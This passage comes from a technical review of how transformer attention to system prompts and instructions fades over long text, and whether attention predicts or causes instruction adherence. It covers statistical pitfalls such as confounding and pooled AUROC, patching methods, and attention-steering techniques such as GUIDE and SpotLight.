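The offset must therefore eventually shrink about as fast as 1/t, apart from logarithmic factors. This limit is informative only when t is much larger than P × e^Δ, where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores that one position computes. In the early layers of trained Pythia-160m, the typical gap is at least 17, and e^17 is about 24 million. For a 26-token prompt, the text would have to be much longer than 600 million tokens. The longest passages in the experiments had about 2,000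 tokens, so the theorem neither predicts nor contradicts the measured exponents.

### Why attention weights don't show how much remains

Relay and attention sinks also make it hard to estimate the rate of forgetting from attention weights, but at different stages of training. In Pythia-160m, attention to the prompt predicted α only around training steps 512 to 1,000. Before that, attention to the prompt didn't capture relay, and afterwards sinks dominated the weights.

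Suppose a system prompt has an attention mass of 0.30, of which 0.25 is on its first token. If the mass on the rest of the prompt falls from 0.05 to 0.01 during the conversation, that part has lost 80% of its attention, but the total has only dropped by 13%, to 0.26. Li and colleagues' measure adds up the weights from the first token of the system prompt onwards, so it may include an attention sink, which could account for part of the plateau within each reply.

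### Giving the prompt its attention back

A better test of cause is to raise attention to the prompt and see whether drift decreases. Li and colleagues did this with a method called split-softmax. At each step, it replaces the attention mass π on the system prompt with

π′ = π^k

where k is between 0 and 1, and scales the other weights so that the total is still 1. With k = 0.5, a mass of 0.10 becomes 0.32 and a mass of 0.01 becomes 0.10. The lower the mass has fallen, the larger the factor by which split-softmax raises it.

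They compared split-softmax with two alternatives in 16-turn conversations, using 20 pairs of system prompts. One alternative repeated the system prompt before user messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, ran the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerated the difference. With all three methods, stronger settings improved adherence but lowered accuracy on MMLU. For the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax generally matched or beat the alternatives on adherence.

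Attention to the system prompt can therefore affect adherence. But split-softmax did best early in the conversation, and repeating the prompt did better later. If lost attention were the main problem, a method that restores it should help most in the later turns. Lost attention could still be the main problem, though, because split-softmax slows the decline without stopping it. With k = 0.5, a fall in attention from 0.40 to 0.10 becomes a fall from 0.63 to 0.32.

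Xiang's correction follows the dilution formula more closely. A constant bias multiplies the prompt's odds by a constant, so it can't stop them from falling. To hold them steady, the bias has to grow with the logarithm of the text's length. Xiang therefore adds

b = s × ln(N / P)

to the scores of the prompt's tokens, where N is the number of tokens so far and s sets the strength. With s = 1 and otherwise even attention, a 100-token prompt would get 53% of the attention after 900 further tokens and 50% after 9,900. With s = 0.5, it would get 26% and 9%.

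As a control, Xiang applied the same bias to an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt. The table gives α in the last layer measured of trained Pythia-160m. It also gives the change in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, so an increase means a loss of fluency:

| Strength s | α, bias on the prompt | Perplexity | α, bias on later text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
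| 0 | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | +0.7% | 0.64 | +0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | +7.1% | 0.59 | +4.2% |
| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

A bias on the prompt slowed forgetting much more than the same bias elsewhere, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the effect. The control also slowed forgetting a little, probably because the first tokens after the prompt already carry some of its information. Xiang reasonably concludes that dilution is necessary for the forgetting in these models. Perplexity rose partly because the test used passages unrelated to the prompts, so attending to the prompts couldn't help the model predict the passages.

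Xiang also tried setting the bias separately for each head to stop its attention to the prompt from falling. In the trained model this overshot, so the prompt's influence increased with distance, and perplexity rose by at least 140%. The overshoot is further evidence that a head's attention to a prompt and the information it carries from that prompt are different quantities.

### More French, and more talk about French

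The offset describes a model's vectors and doesn't measure how well the model follows instructions. To test that, Xiang told two small chat models to answer only in French and had each write 2,048 tokens. With s = 0.5, the share of answers entirely in French rose from 31% to 94% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the strength of the bias.

The bias also raised the share of the larger model's outputs that discussed the instruction in their second half, from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of this discussion was filler, because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended.

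In a more natural test, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote a story over eight turns, and the user asked for each new chapter in English. Without a bias, 25 of 32 conversations stayed in French throughout. With the growing bias, 27 did at the lower strength and 29 at the higher one. The model didn't talk about its instruction more than usual in the late turns, but its replies were about 10% shorter. A difference of four conversations could easily be due to chance, and Xiang describes these results as trends.

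The comparison with a constant bias is more informative. Xiang gave it the same average strength as the growing bias, so it added more attention early in the conversation and less later. It kept 27 or 28 of the 32 conversations in French, and in the 2,048-token test of the same model it also did as well as the growing bias, with less talk about the instruction. If drift came mainly from lost attention, the growing bias should have had an advantage because it makes up for the loss. Xiang concludes that the extra attention helps and that its timing doesn't matter. The claim about timing is less certain, because 32 conversations per condition are too few to reveal a modest advantage.

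### Training that shifts attention

Developers can also train a model to prioritise its system prompt. *HIPO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning. A judge model gives each answer one score for following the system prompt and another for satisfying the user. Training maximises the user score while requiring the system prompt score to average at least 0.7, and a penalty grows whenever compliance falls short. Half of the prompts contain a conflict, such as a user asking for the eight parts of speech when the system prompt forbids giving answers.

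On the conflicting prompts, training raised Qwen3-1.7B's compliance from 0.56 to 0.70 and its score for satisfying the user from 0.26 to 0.47. Chen and colleagues then compared attention before and after training on 200 prompts, measuring it at the last position before the answer and using only the heads in each layer that attended furthest back. Average attention to the system prompt rose from 0.822 to 0.827, and average attention to the user's message fell from 0.099 to 0.095.

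The change is statistically significant but very small. In a single head, a bias of about 0.035 would produce the same shift. Xiang's bias with s = 0.5 is more than 30 times as large, at about 1.15, when the text is ten times as long as the prompt. The system prompt's share of attention also probably includes the attention sink, since less than 0.08 of the attention fell outside the two messages. The sink could therefore mask a larger change in attention to the instruction itself.

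Chen and colleagues warn that attention weights are not proof of causation. Training adjusted all of the model's parameters, including those that determine what a head carries from a token and how the MLP layers respond. The shift in attention may have improved compliance or may be a side effect of other changes in the model. Li and colleagues' comparison of LLaMA2-7B with its chat version has the same limitation, because training on human feedback changed much else besides increasing attention to the system prompt.

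Chen and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-1.7B that would make a useful comparison. Compliance on conflicting prompts fell to 0.49 in the version trained only to satisfy the user and reached 0.75 in the one trained only to follow the system prompt. If attention to the system prompt fell in the first and rose in the second, the link between attention and compliance would be much more convincing. If it rose in both, the shift would look like a general effect of training. Swapping attention patterns between the models before and after training would be a more direct test.

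Chen and colleagues also ran split-softmax on five models without any training. On the conflicting prompts, compliance rose by 0.01 in four models and fell by 0.06 in the fifth, Phi-3. These were single exchanges, so there was no long conversation over which attention could fade. In the heads measured, 82% of Qwen3-1.7B's attention already went to the system prompt, which left little room to increase it. The failure is therefore weak evidence about drift, but it suggests that a model can disobey a system prompt for reasons that more attention won't fix.

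### Cause or companion?

Fading can happen without drift. Xiang let models continue freely from different prompts and trained a simple classifier to identify the prompt from a short stretch of the generated text. After 512 tokens, the classifier still identified the prompt's language with 81% accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the text after the prompt was held constant, the trace of the prompt's language in the model's vectors faded at nearly the same rate as the trace of a single changed word. The language persisted mainly because the earlier text was already in that language. Similarly, a chatbot that has answered in French five times is likely to continue in French, even if little of its attention goes to the original instruction.

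VerIFY's edited replies show the reverse, with adherence falling sharply while length barely changed. Fading attention alone is therefore not enough to cause drift, and some drift can be explained without it. It probably still contributes, because extra attention to the instruction improved adherence in both sets of experiments that tried it on longer outputs. The most plausible explanation is that dilution weakens the instruction relative to the recent text, and whether the model keeps following the instruction then depends on the recent text.

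If fading attention explains drift, it should do more harm when replies that follow a rule look like ordinary ones. A model told to write in French can infer the rule from its earlier French replies. But a reply that avoids the word "green" looks like any other, so the model has to keep getting that rule from the original instruction. VerIFY could be used to test this prediction because it includes both kinds of rule, among them fixed opening words and forbidden words. Adding Xiang's bias to conversations with edited replies would show how much drift remains when attention to the instruction no longer fades.

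## What can a correlation between attention and output quality establish?

Over a long conversation, attention to the system prompt and adherence to it both tend to fall, but the drop in attention accounts for only part of the drop in adherence. This correlation, like any other between attention and output quality, could mean that attention predicts good answers, that changing attention would produce better ones, or that attention explains why an answer was good or bad, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

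### Prediction, control and explanation

For the prompt that asks for exactly three bullet points, the claims look like this:

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention predicts quality | Summaries have three bullets more often when "exactly three" gets more attention | A correlation that holds for new prompts |
| Changing attention would change quality | More attention to "exactly three" would produce more summaries with three bullets | An experiment that changes attention and nothing else |
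| Attention explains quality | This summary has five bullets because "exactly three" got too little attention | A rerun of this case with more attention, and evidence that low attention was what went wrong |

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Its rungs are association, intervention and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened in the same case if one thing had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of models and judged that readers could take about half the claims as stronger than their evidence, often because of verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". They attribute the problem to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable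 findings.

More attention can improve an answer even when low attention did not cause the error, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that was not caused by a lack of aspirin. For example, extra attention to "do not use the word Paris" might overcome a model's tendency to answer "Paris", even if the model had already attended to the instruction as much as it does when it follows it. Increasing attention in an experiment would then show that attention can control the outcome, but not that low attention caused the original failure.

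### A correlation without an effect

Difficulty is an obvious confounder. Take 200 prompts, half of them easy and half hard. The model answers 90% of the easy prompts and 30% of the hard ones correctly, however it distributes its attention. But 80 of the easy prompts and only 20 of the hard ones get high attention on their relevant tokens:

| Prompts | Correct with high attention | Correct with low attention |
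|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hard | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All | 78 of 100 (78%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

Accuracy is 36 percentage points higher on prompts with high attention, although attention makes no difference within either kind of prompt. The correlation is 0.37 and the AUROC is 0.69, so a monitor could reasonably use attention to flag doubtful answers. But raising attention on all 200 prompts would leave accuracy at 60% (120 correct answers), rather than raise it to the 78% seen on high-attention prompts.

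Differences in difficulty can also make helpful attention look harmful in a raw comparison. Suppose high attention adds 10 percentage points to accuracy on easy and hard prompts alike, but occurs more often on hard ones. With high attention, the model gets 95% of 20 easy prompts and 35% of 80 hard ones right, or 47% overall. With low attention, it gets 85% of 80 easy prompts and 25% of 20 hard ones right, or 73% overall.

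In real data, the confounder may be hard to recognise. It could be the person's fame in questions about people, or the number of contradictory statements in long documents.

### Differences between prompts and between answers

Comparing several answers to one prompt removes this problem. But a study can collect many answers per prompt and still report a figure that mostly compares different prompts. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives the formula:

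pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within prompts + (1 − λ) × AUROC between prompts

Each comparison pairs a correct answer with a wrong one, and λ is the share of pairs in which both answers come from the same prompt. A predictor that depends only on the prompt gives every answer to a given prompt the same score, so its AUROC within prompts is exactly 0.5, but its pooled AUROC can still be very high.

λ is usually tiny. With 100 prompts and 10 answers to each, half of them correct, there are 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs. Only 100 × 25 = 2,500 of these, or 1%, come from the same prompt.

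*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested the logit gap, a measure of a model's certainty, on pairs of correct and wrong answers. The logit gap ranked the correct answer higher in 80.1% of pairs from different questions, but in only 58.3% of pairs from the same question. The pooled AUROC was still 0.799, because about 99% of the pairs came from different questions. AUROC was higher for pairs from different questions in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and measure. These results don't show that attention is also worse at ranking answers to the same question, but a pooled AUROC for attention can't rule that out.

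### Errors that change attention

The quality of an answer so far may affect where the model attends as it writes the rest. A model that has just written a fourth bullet might attend to "exactly three" because its text now conflicts with that instruction. This could explain the high attention to constraints near the end of failed maths answers.

If a model's vectors are recorded before it starts answering, the answer can't have affected them. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded vectors after a model had read a question but before it produced a token. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on those vectors, predicted whether the answer would be correct. The difficulty of the question can still affect the vectors.

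A researcher comparing answers to the same prompt has to measure attention while the model writes them. In a given model, the text so far determines the attention weights, apart from rounding. Two answers can therefore differ in attention only after their words differ, and those words may themselves influence the rest of the answer.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) illustrates the problem with a looped language model, which runs the same layers several times. It used a probe on the model's internal state to compare correct and incorrect answers to the same question before the result appeared in either. The probe gave the correct answer the higher score in 71% of 237 pairs. But in 185 of the pairs, the result appeared first in the incorrect answer, and the probe was right in 76% of these. In the other 52 pairs it was right in 52%, barely better than chance.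 The probe had apparently learned to detect how soon the model would state its result. A simple classifier given only the text of the same 48 tokens was right in 76% of all 237 pairs, so access to the internal state brought no advantage.

### Base rates, searches and lengths

Researchers often start with failed answers and look for a pattern in their attention. A pattern that appears in most failures is a warning sign only if it is less common in successes. Suppose 20% of all answers fail, and 90% of those failures have the pattern. If half of the successes also have it, 31% of the answers with the pattern fail, which makes it a modest warning sign. If 93% of the successes have it, only 19.5% of the answers with the pattern fail, slightly below the overall failure rate. Rana found almost exactly these rates, 90% in failures and 93% in successes, for a supposed sign that a model was not following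 instructions.

Searching through many attention heads creates another kind of false positive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for their number. The 2025 paper reports a similar result from a language model with random weights. Some components of the model's vectors correlated with the sentiment of 300 film review sentences at the 5% level, and a simple classifier trained on the vectors had some success at predicting sentiment.

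A search over many attention heads can easily find a correlation by chance. With 200 prompts and 1,024 heads that are unrelated to output quality and vary independently, the strongest correlation would typically be about 0.24, positive or negative. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, would require a correlation of about 0.28.

A pattern can be real but have nothing to do with what the model learned, and neither this correction nor a test on new prompts would reveal that. For this case, *The Dead Salmons* recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. An untrained copy also gives each token less attention as the prompt grows, so its attention would predict errors on any benchmark where long prompts are harder. The trained model's attention has to predict errors better than the untrained copy's does.

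Answer length is another rival explanation. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that response length alone often matched or beat more sophisticated hallucination detectors, because responses with hallucinations tended to be longer. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) checked whether length could explain its attention-based detector's results, and reports an AUROC of 0.36 for length on one set of trivia questions. Length did help predict reliability there, because the AUROC becomes 0.64 when shorter answers are counted as the more reliable ones.

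A researcher can compare prompts of different lengths by asking the same questions at each length. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) took 20 questions from its 2,000-token condition and repeated them unchanged in every longer one, three times each. This keeps question difficulty the same across lengths, but it doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of content, since the added text may contain statements that compete with the answer. Liu's design separates them by holding length constant and changing only the surrounding text.

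### How a real effect can go unnoticed

If attention affects output quality only below a certain level, as it seemed to in Liu's retrieval task, a study whose prompts all stay above that level will find no correlation.

A lack of variation has a similar effect. Let r be the correlation across prompts of all kinds, and let u be the spread of attention in a narrower set of prompts as a fraction of the full spread. If the relationship is linear, the correlation in the narrower set is

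r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation of 0.5 shrinks to 0.14 if attention varies only a quarter as much. A researcher would then need about 380 prompts, instead of 29, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Attention could easily vary this little across short prompts built from one template, like Rana's.

Averaging can cancel effects as well as dilute them. If more attention from one head improves the output and more attention from another worsens it, their mean attention may have no relation to quality. Effects can also cancel when results are averaged across prompts. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) criticises a well-known analysis of 26 attention heads for comparing only the average performance of the full model and the reduced one, because errors in opposite directions can then offset each other.

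A model may also have more than one way to reach an answer. In *Matching Object or Relation* (2026), Gemma-4-26B, a model that takes images as well as text, had to match patterns by an abstract relation. Setting the output of three heads to zero lowered the accuracy of its direct answers to chance, but with the same heads zeroed, its accuracy was 100% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Attention in those heads could therefore be decisive for direct answers without affecting answers that follow written reasoning. On a separate set of visual puzzles, removing these three heads did more harm than removing three at random, which supports the choice of heads.

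For all these reasons, a null result should come with a confidence interval and a description of how much attention varied.

### Matching and prediction

A study with only one answer per prompt can compare prompts of similar difficulty. Rana matched prompts by the probability of the forbidden word when the prompt did not forbid it. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) grouped questions by how many of three other models had solved them. Within these groups, the confidence that models stated in words still separated correct from incorrect attempts with an AUROC of 0.74, so it did not just reflect question difficulty.

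Regression can adjust for several factors at once. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) tested whether reasoning was more often correct when the model's uncertainty fell steadily. Its regression on 300 maths problems adjusted for question length, reasoning length and, as a proxy for difficulty, the agreement among three sampled answers. The odds of a correct answer were still 2.4 times as high when uncertainty fell steadily, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 4.0.

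Both methods assume that the proxy captures the difficulty that matters, and a rough proxy removes less confounding than one might expect. In the example of 200 prompts, suppose a fifth of the easy prompts and a fifth of the hard ones are mislabelled. Among the prompts labelled easy, accuracy is then 86% with high attention and 60% with low attention. Among those labelled hard, it is 60% and 34%. The gap within each group is still 26 points, compared with the original 36, even though attention has no effect on accuracy in this example.

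Confounding matters less if the aim is only to predict errors. Attention then needs to improve predictions for new prompts beyond what simpler information provides. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared attention with the model's confidence and with the popularity of the person or thing in the question. Two other baselines are also useful, one using only the question and one using only the words of the answer. In the study of looped models, the question's features and the answer's log-probabilities together reached an AUROC of 0.681, against 0.683 for the hidden states. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) reports that a classifier using only the answer's words reached 0.84 on HaluBench, a set of answers with and without support in a source, despite seeing neither the source nor the question. The paper therefore filtered the dataset before testing its own detectors.

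Prediction on held-out prompts assumes that future prompts will resemble them. It also says nothing about what would happen if someone changed the attention.

### Attention knockout

An attention knockout sets the attention scores of chosen tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. Their weights become 0, and the other weights grow in proportion. If the instruction had received 0.10 of a head's total attention weight, every other weight in that head grows by 11%.

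The method assumes that blocking attention does no damage of its own, but Liu's results with masked filler give reason to doubt this. A good control is to block attention to an equally long stretch of other text that received about the same attention.

The choice of positions also determines what the experiment tests. If the researcher blocks only the last position's attention to the instruction, information from the instruction can still reach that position through the tokens in between. If the researcher blocks attention from every later token, the effect is almost the same as deleting the instruction from the prompt, so the experiment shows that the instruction matters but not how much attention it needs. In either case, a knockout that worsens the output shows only that some attention is better than none, and doubling the attention might do nothing. Rana names targeted knockouts as the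 missing step in the study of forbidden words.

### Activation patching and mediation

Activation patching disrupts a model less, because the inserted values come from a real run. The method is based on mediation analysis. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) describes the parts of the model as mediators on the causal path from input to output, and patching one part measures how much it contributes to the answer. An early experiment used the prompt "The nurse said that". Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the likely next word from "she" to "he", and patching individual heads shows which ones contribute to the change.

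Here is an invented example for one head and the instruction "exactly three":

| Prompt | Head's output taken from | Probability of three bullets |
|---|---|---|
| With the instruction | Run with the instruction | 0.90 |
| With the instruction | Run without it | 0.60 |
| Without the instruction | Run with it | 0.30 |
| Without the instruction | Run without it | 0.20 |

The instruction's total effect is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. Corrupting the head in a normal run (noising) lowers the probability by 0.30, or 43% of the total effect. Restoring the head in a run without the instruction (denoising) raises it by 0.10, or 14%.

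Neither figure is a mistake. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two procedures estimate different quantities. The difference between them is an interaction:

interaction = Y(both) − Y(head only) − Y(rest only) + Y(neither)

Y is the outcome, and the words in brackets state which parts of the model process the prompt with the instruction. In the example, the interaction is 0.90 − 0.30 − 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.20, so this head has a larger effect when the rest of the model also processes the prompt with the instruction. The interaction can also be negative. If either of two heads is enough to produce three bullets, corrupting one has no effect, but restoring one when both are corrupted brings back the three bullets.

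Interactions are expected in a transformer because the residual stream always carries information around whichever part the researcher patches. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by both procedures. The rankings correlated at 0.996 on a grammar task where the two prompts differed by one word. On tasks with less similar prompts, the correlation was much lower, down to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. Noising one head at a time also misses backup heads, which take over when the main heads fail. Researchers found these in GPT-2 only by disabling several heads together.

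Patching therefore assumes that interactions are small unless the researcher measures them. The researcher must also choose what to corrupt, what to insert and which output to measure, and *The Weight of Silence* (2026) notes that these choices can change the conclusion for the same model and dataset. Joshi and colleagues add that a successful patch doesn't show that the patched part is necessary or the only route, and they recommend testing in both directions.

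Patching a head's output replaces the effects of both its attention weights and its value vectors, so any change in the model's output can't be attributed to attention alone. To isolate attention, the researcher has to insert only the weights and keep the original values, which works best when the two prompts have the same number of tokens.

### A model study

The study below combines these designs to test whether models follow an instruction more often when they attend to it more. The sample sizes are rough estimates that allow for moderate differences between prompts.

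1. Choose several open-weight models of different sizes and families. Write 1,500 prompts, each with one constraint whose first violation has an exact position, such as a ban on commas or on a particular word.
2. For each model, generate eight answers per prompt and keep 600 prompts on which it obeyed between two and six times. Discard these answers, because they determined the selection. Use 200 prompts for development and 400 for the test.
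3. Generate 16 new answers to each prompt. A program marks whether each answer follows the constraint and where it first breaks it. Score the content separately.
4. On the development prompts, select up to 10 heads and fix one formula for attention mass on the constraint, including its final punctuation mark and excluding the attention sink.
5. Compare every failed answer with the successful answers to the same prompt. Measure attention up to the token before the violation, and over the same number of tokens in the successful answers. The violation then can't have affected the measurement, and length is equal.
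6. Use the AUROC within prompts, averaged over the test prompts, as the main outcome. With four failures and 12 successes per prompt, the 95% interval is about ±0.02. Compute it by resampling whole prompts, as Rana did, because answers to the same prompt are not independent.
7. Compare attention with the log-probability of the text so far, a classifier that uses only the words so far, and attention in a copy of the model with random weights.
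8. For each test prompt, take an answer that still obeys the constraint and cut it off at a random point. Continue it eight times under each of four conditions. One leaves attention alone, one halves the odds of the constraint in the selected heads, one doubles them, and one doubles the odds of an equally long control passage. The 95% interval for the difference in adherence between two conditions is about ±3 points.

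The researcher should decide before the test which effects are too small to matter. If that limit is an AUROC of 0.53, an interval entirely below it counts against the claim that attention predicts adherence. Attention would also have little practical use if the words alone predicted violations equally well. If the untrained copy's attention predicted violations as well as the trained model's, the correlation would probably come from the positions and lengths of the texts.

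The causal claim would fail if doubling the constraint's attention odds barely changed adherence, or changed it no more than the change to the control passage did. If adherence rose but correctness fell, that would count against the broader claim that more attention to an instruction means a better answer.

The two halves of the study could also produce conflicting results. If attention predicts violations but changing it has no effect, something else causes both the low attention and the violations. If changing attention reduces violations but natural differences in attention don't predict them, the change is fixing failures that attention did not cause.

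### From open models to closed ones

Outsiders can't run this study on most of the largest commercial models, because their owners don't give access to attention weights. The nearest substitute is a proxy, an open model that reads a text another model wrote. *FlashAttention with Statistics* had Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters read a source, a question and a finished answer, then used measurements of the models' internals to predict whether the source supported the answer. The smallest set of attention features had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.64, depending on the dataset and proxy size. The best language model judges reached 0.62 to 0.76 on the same three datasets.

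Even an accurate proxy would show only that unsupported answers produce recognisable attention patterns in a second model that reads them. The model that wrote the answers might have attended to quite different tokens.

The alternative is to extrapolate from open models, and some findings carry over between them. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that probes could predict whether answers would be correct in models from three families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and that a probe trained only on trivia was also useful on other factual questions.

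Reasoning may limit such transfers. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes to predict whether the majority of five answers would be correct. With gpt-oss-20b set to reason at length, a linear probe had an AUROC of only 0.64, while a small neural network trained on the same vectors reached 0.76, so the vectors still held information that the linear probe couldn't use. The damaged Gemma model gives stronger reason for caution, because heads that were essential for its direct answers became dispensable once it reasoned in writing. Many closed models reason at length by default, so evidence from short direct answers may describe a process they seldom use.

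The methods may not carry over to trained models either. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 tiny transformers with exactly known computations, which researchers use to test interpretability methods. In 99 of them, every interaction was practically zero. A patching method that passes its tests on these models can therefore still give misleading results on a trained one.

A stronger model also breaks fewer rules, so the shortage of failures on benchmarks such as IFEval would be more severe.

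Testing open models of different sizes would give some idea of how far to extrapolate. If doubling attention had about the same effect from 1 billion to several hundred billion parameters, with and without written reasoning, it would be reasonable to expect a similar effect in a closed model of comparable design. If the effect shrank steadily with size, results from small models would provide little evidence about the largest ones.

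Anyone who can send prompts to a closed model can also test predictions about its behaviour. If competition for attention weakens an instruction, text that resembles the instruction should lower adherence more than neutral text of the same length. A positive result would fit the attention hypothesis, but it would fit equally well if the model attends to both passages and doesn't reliably follow the right one.

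## Does raising attention to chosen tokens improve the output?

Attention steering shifts a model's attention towards tokens that a user has marked. Comparing answers with and without steering is the most direct way to test whether attention affects them. In most published tests, the steered model follows its instructions more often. The gains vary widely between tasks, though, and strong steering can make a model neglect the question.

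### Four ways to shift attention

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023) introduced PASTA, the oldest of the main methods. First, a researcher steers one attention head at a time on a set of example prompts and keeps the heads that improve the results most. Then, in those heads only, PASTA multiplies the weights on all unmarked tokens by a small factor α, normally 0.01, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. This multiplies the ratio of attention on marked tokens to attention on unmarked tokens by 100. The search for heads is slow because it takes 102,400 runs for 1,024 heads and 100 example prompts, and a new model or a new kind of instruction may require another search.

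GUIDE, the method in *Pay Attention to What Matters*, needs no search. The user puts tags around the important words, and GUIDE adds a constant Δ to the raw attention scores of those tokens. The paper recommends a Δ of 2 for an instruction and 1 for a fact, which multiply the ratio of attention on the tagged tokens to attention on the other tokens by 7.4 and 2.7, respectively.

SpotLight, which Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, propose, intervenes only where attention is low. In every head and layer, and at every position, it measures the attention mass ψ on the marked tokens. If ψ is below a target τ, SpotLight adds a bias of ln(τ/ψ) to their scores, and otherwise it does nothing. With a target of 0.10 and a mass of 0.02, the bias is ln 5, or 1.61. The new mass is

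τ / (1 + τ − ψ) = 0.10 / 1.08 = 0.093

This is slightly below the target, because rescaling the weights takes back part of the increase.

InstABoost, from Guardieiro and colleagues, adds the same bias B to the instruction's attention scores in all heads and layers. It is almost the same operation as GUIDE, although the paper doesn't compare the two. The main differences are that InstABoost comes with a theory and that its developers tuned the factor e^B between 1 and 20 for each task.

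Here is what each method does to a single head:

| Attention mass before | PASTA, α = 0.01 (selected heads) | GUIDE, Δ = 2 | SpotLight, target 0.10 | InstABoost, e^B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.007 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| 0.02 | 0.671 | 0.131 | 0.093 | 0.169 |
| 0.10 | 0.917 | 0.451 | 0.100 | 0.526 |
| 0.50 | 0.990 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.909 |

SpotLight makes the largest relative change in heads that almost ignored the instruction and no change in heads that already attended to it. A constant bias adds the most attention in heads between these extremes. PASTA changes attention drastically in every head where it is applied. For example, in a head that gave the instruction 0.10 of its attention, PASTA reduces the share for the rest of the prompt from 0.90 to 0.083.

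These methods can be more alike than their descriptions suggest. *The Safety Operator* (2026), for example, describes PASTA as multiplying the weights on the marked tokens by a factor above 1. After rescaling, this has the same effect as shrinking all the other weights. The methods differ mainly in which attention heads they steer and how strongly.

### French summaries and the Influence measure

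The best-known result for GUIDE comes from prompts that begin "Summarize in French" and continue with a web text, usually in English. The researchers drew 20 texts from each of several length bands and had Mistral-7B Instruct write 10 summaries of each. Without steering, 29.4% of the summaries were in French, compared with 60.4% with a Δ of 2. Writing the instruction in capitals or putting "Important:" before it made no notable difference. Fine-tuning the model for the task matched GUIDE only after about a million tokens of training text.

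GUIDE also raised Mistral's success at finding a planted sentence in a long text from 87.0% to 92.1%. The results for Gemma-2 2B, a smaller model, are a useful check because they include capitals for every task:

| Task | No steering | Capitals | GUIDE, best Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary in French | 43.4% | 40.8% | 59.8% |
| Finding a planted sentence | 65.2% | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Output in a given JSON format | 14.4% | 21.1% | 24.1% |

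Capitals produced almost all of the gain on the planted sentence and about two thirds of the gain on JSON. French was the only task on which steering achieved something that capitals could not. When the bias was raised to a Δ of 5, which multiplies the odds by 148, Gemma's rate of French summaries fell to 0.2%.

The researchers compared the quality of steered and unsteered summaries using BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning to a reference, here a summary by Llama 3 70B. The steered summary scored higher in 49% of the comparisons with a Δ of 2 and 38.5% with a Δ of 5, which suggests that moderate steering does little harm to quality. However, both summaries in each pair were in French, so the comparison leaves out the most important cases, in which the model would have used another language without steering.

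The same paper introduces Influence, a measure of how far an instruction's effect spreads through the model. It corrects an older measure, attention rollout. Both start by giving the instruction's tokens a value of 1 and all other tokens 0, then update every token layer by layer. Rollout takes a plain average of a token's old value and the value of what it attends to. Influence weights the two by the lengths of the vectors involved:

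new influence = (‖E‖ × old influence + ‖U‖ × influence of what was read) / (‖E‖ + ‖U‖)

E is the token's vector before the attention layer, and U is what attention adds to it. In Mistral, E is typically about 100 times as long as U. Suppose a token whose influence value is 0 so far gives the instruction 0.10 of its attention. Rollout raises that value to 0.05, while Influence raises it to 0.10 / 101, or about 0.001.

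The researchers then tested how well each measure predicted success in the unsteered model. These are the AUROC values:

| Task | Influence | Attention rollout | Raw attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary in French | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Finding a planted sentence | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| JSON format | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

With its sign reversed, rollout predicts compliance better than Influence does, with an AUROC of 0.76 on French (up from 0.24) and 0.69 on JSON. The paper instead treats rollout's low original scores as a sign that it misrepresents what the model focuses on. It attributes them to rollout growing as the text gets longer, while compliance falls. If so, text length predicts failure by itself, and Influence may do well mainly because it shrinks with length. The comparison doesn't include length as a predictor, so this remains open.

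Influence also helps users choose Δ. They run the prompt once in normal type and once with the instruction in capitals, then set Δ to the difference in the logarithm of Influence between the two runs. However, GUIDE usually changed the output more than capitals did, even when the two had similar Influence, so Influence doesn't account for everything that affects the output.

### SpotLight on seven models

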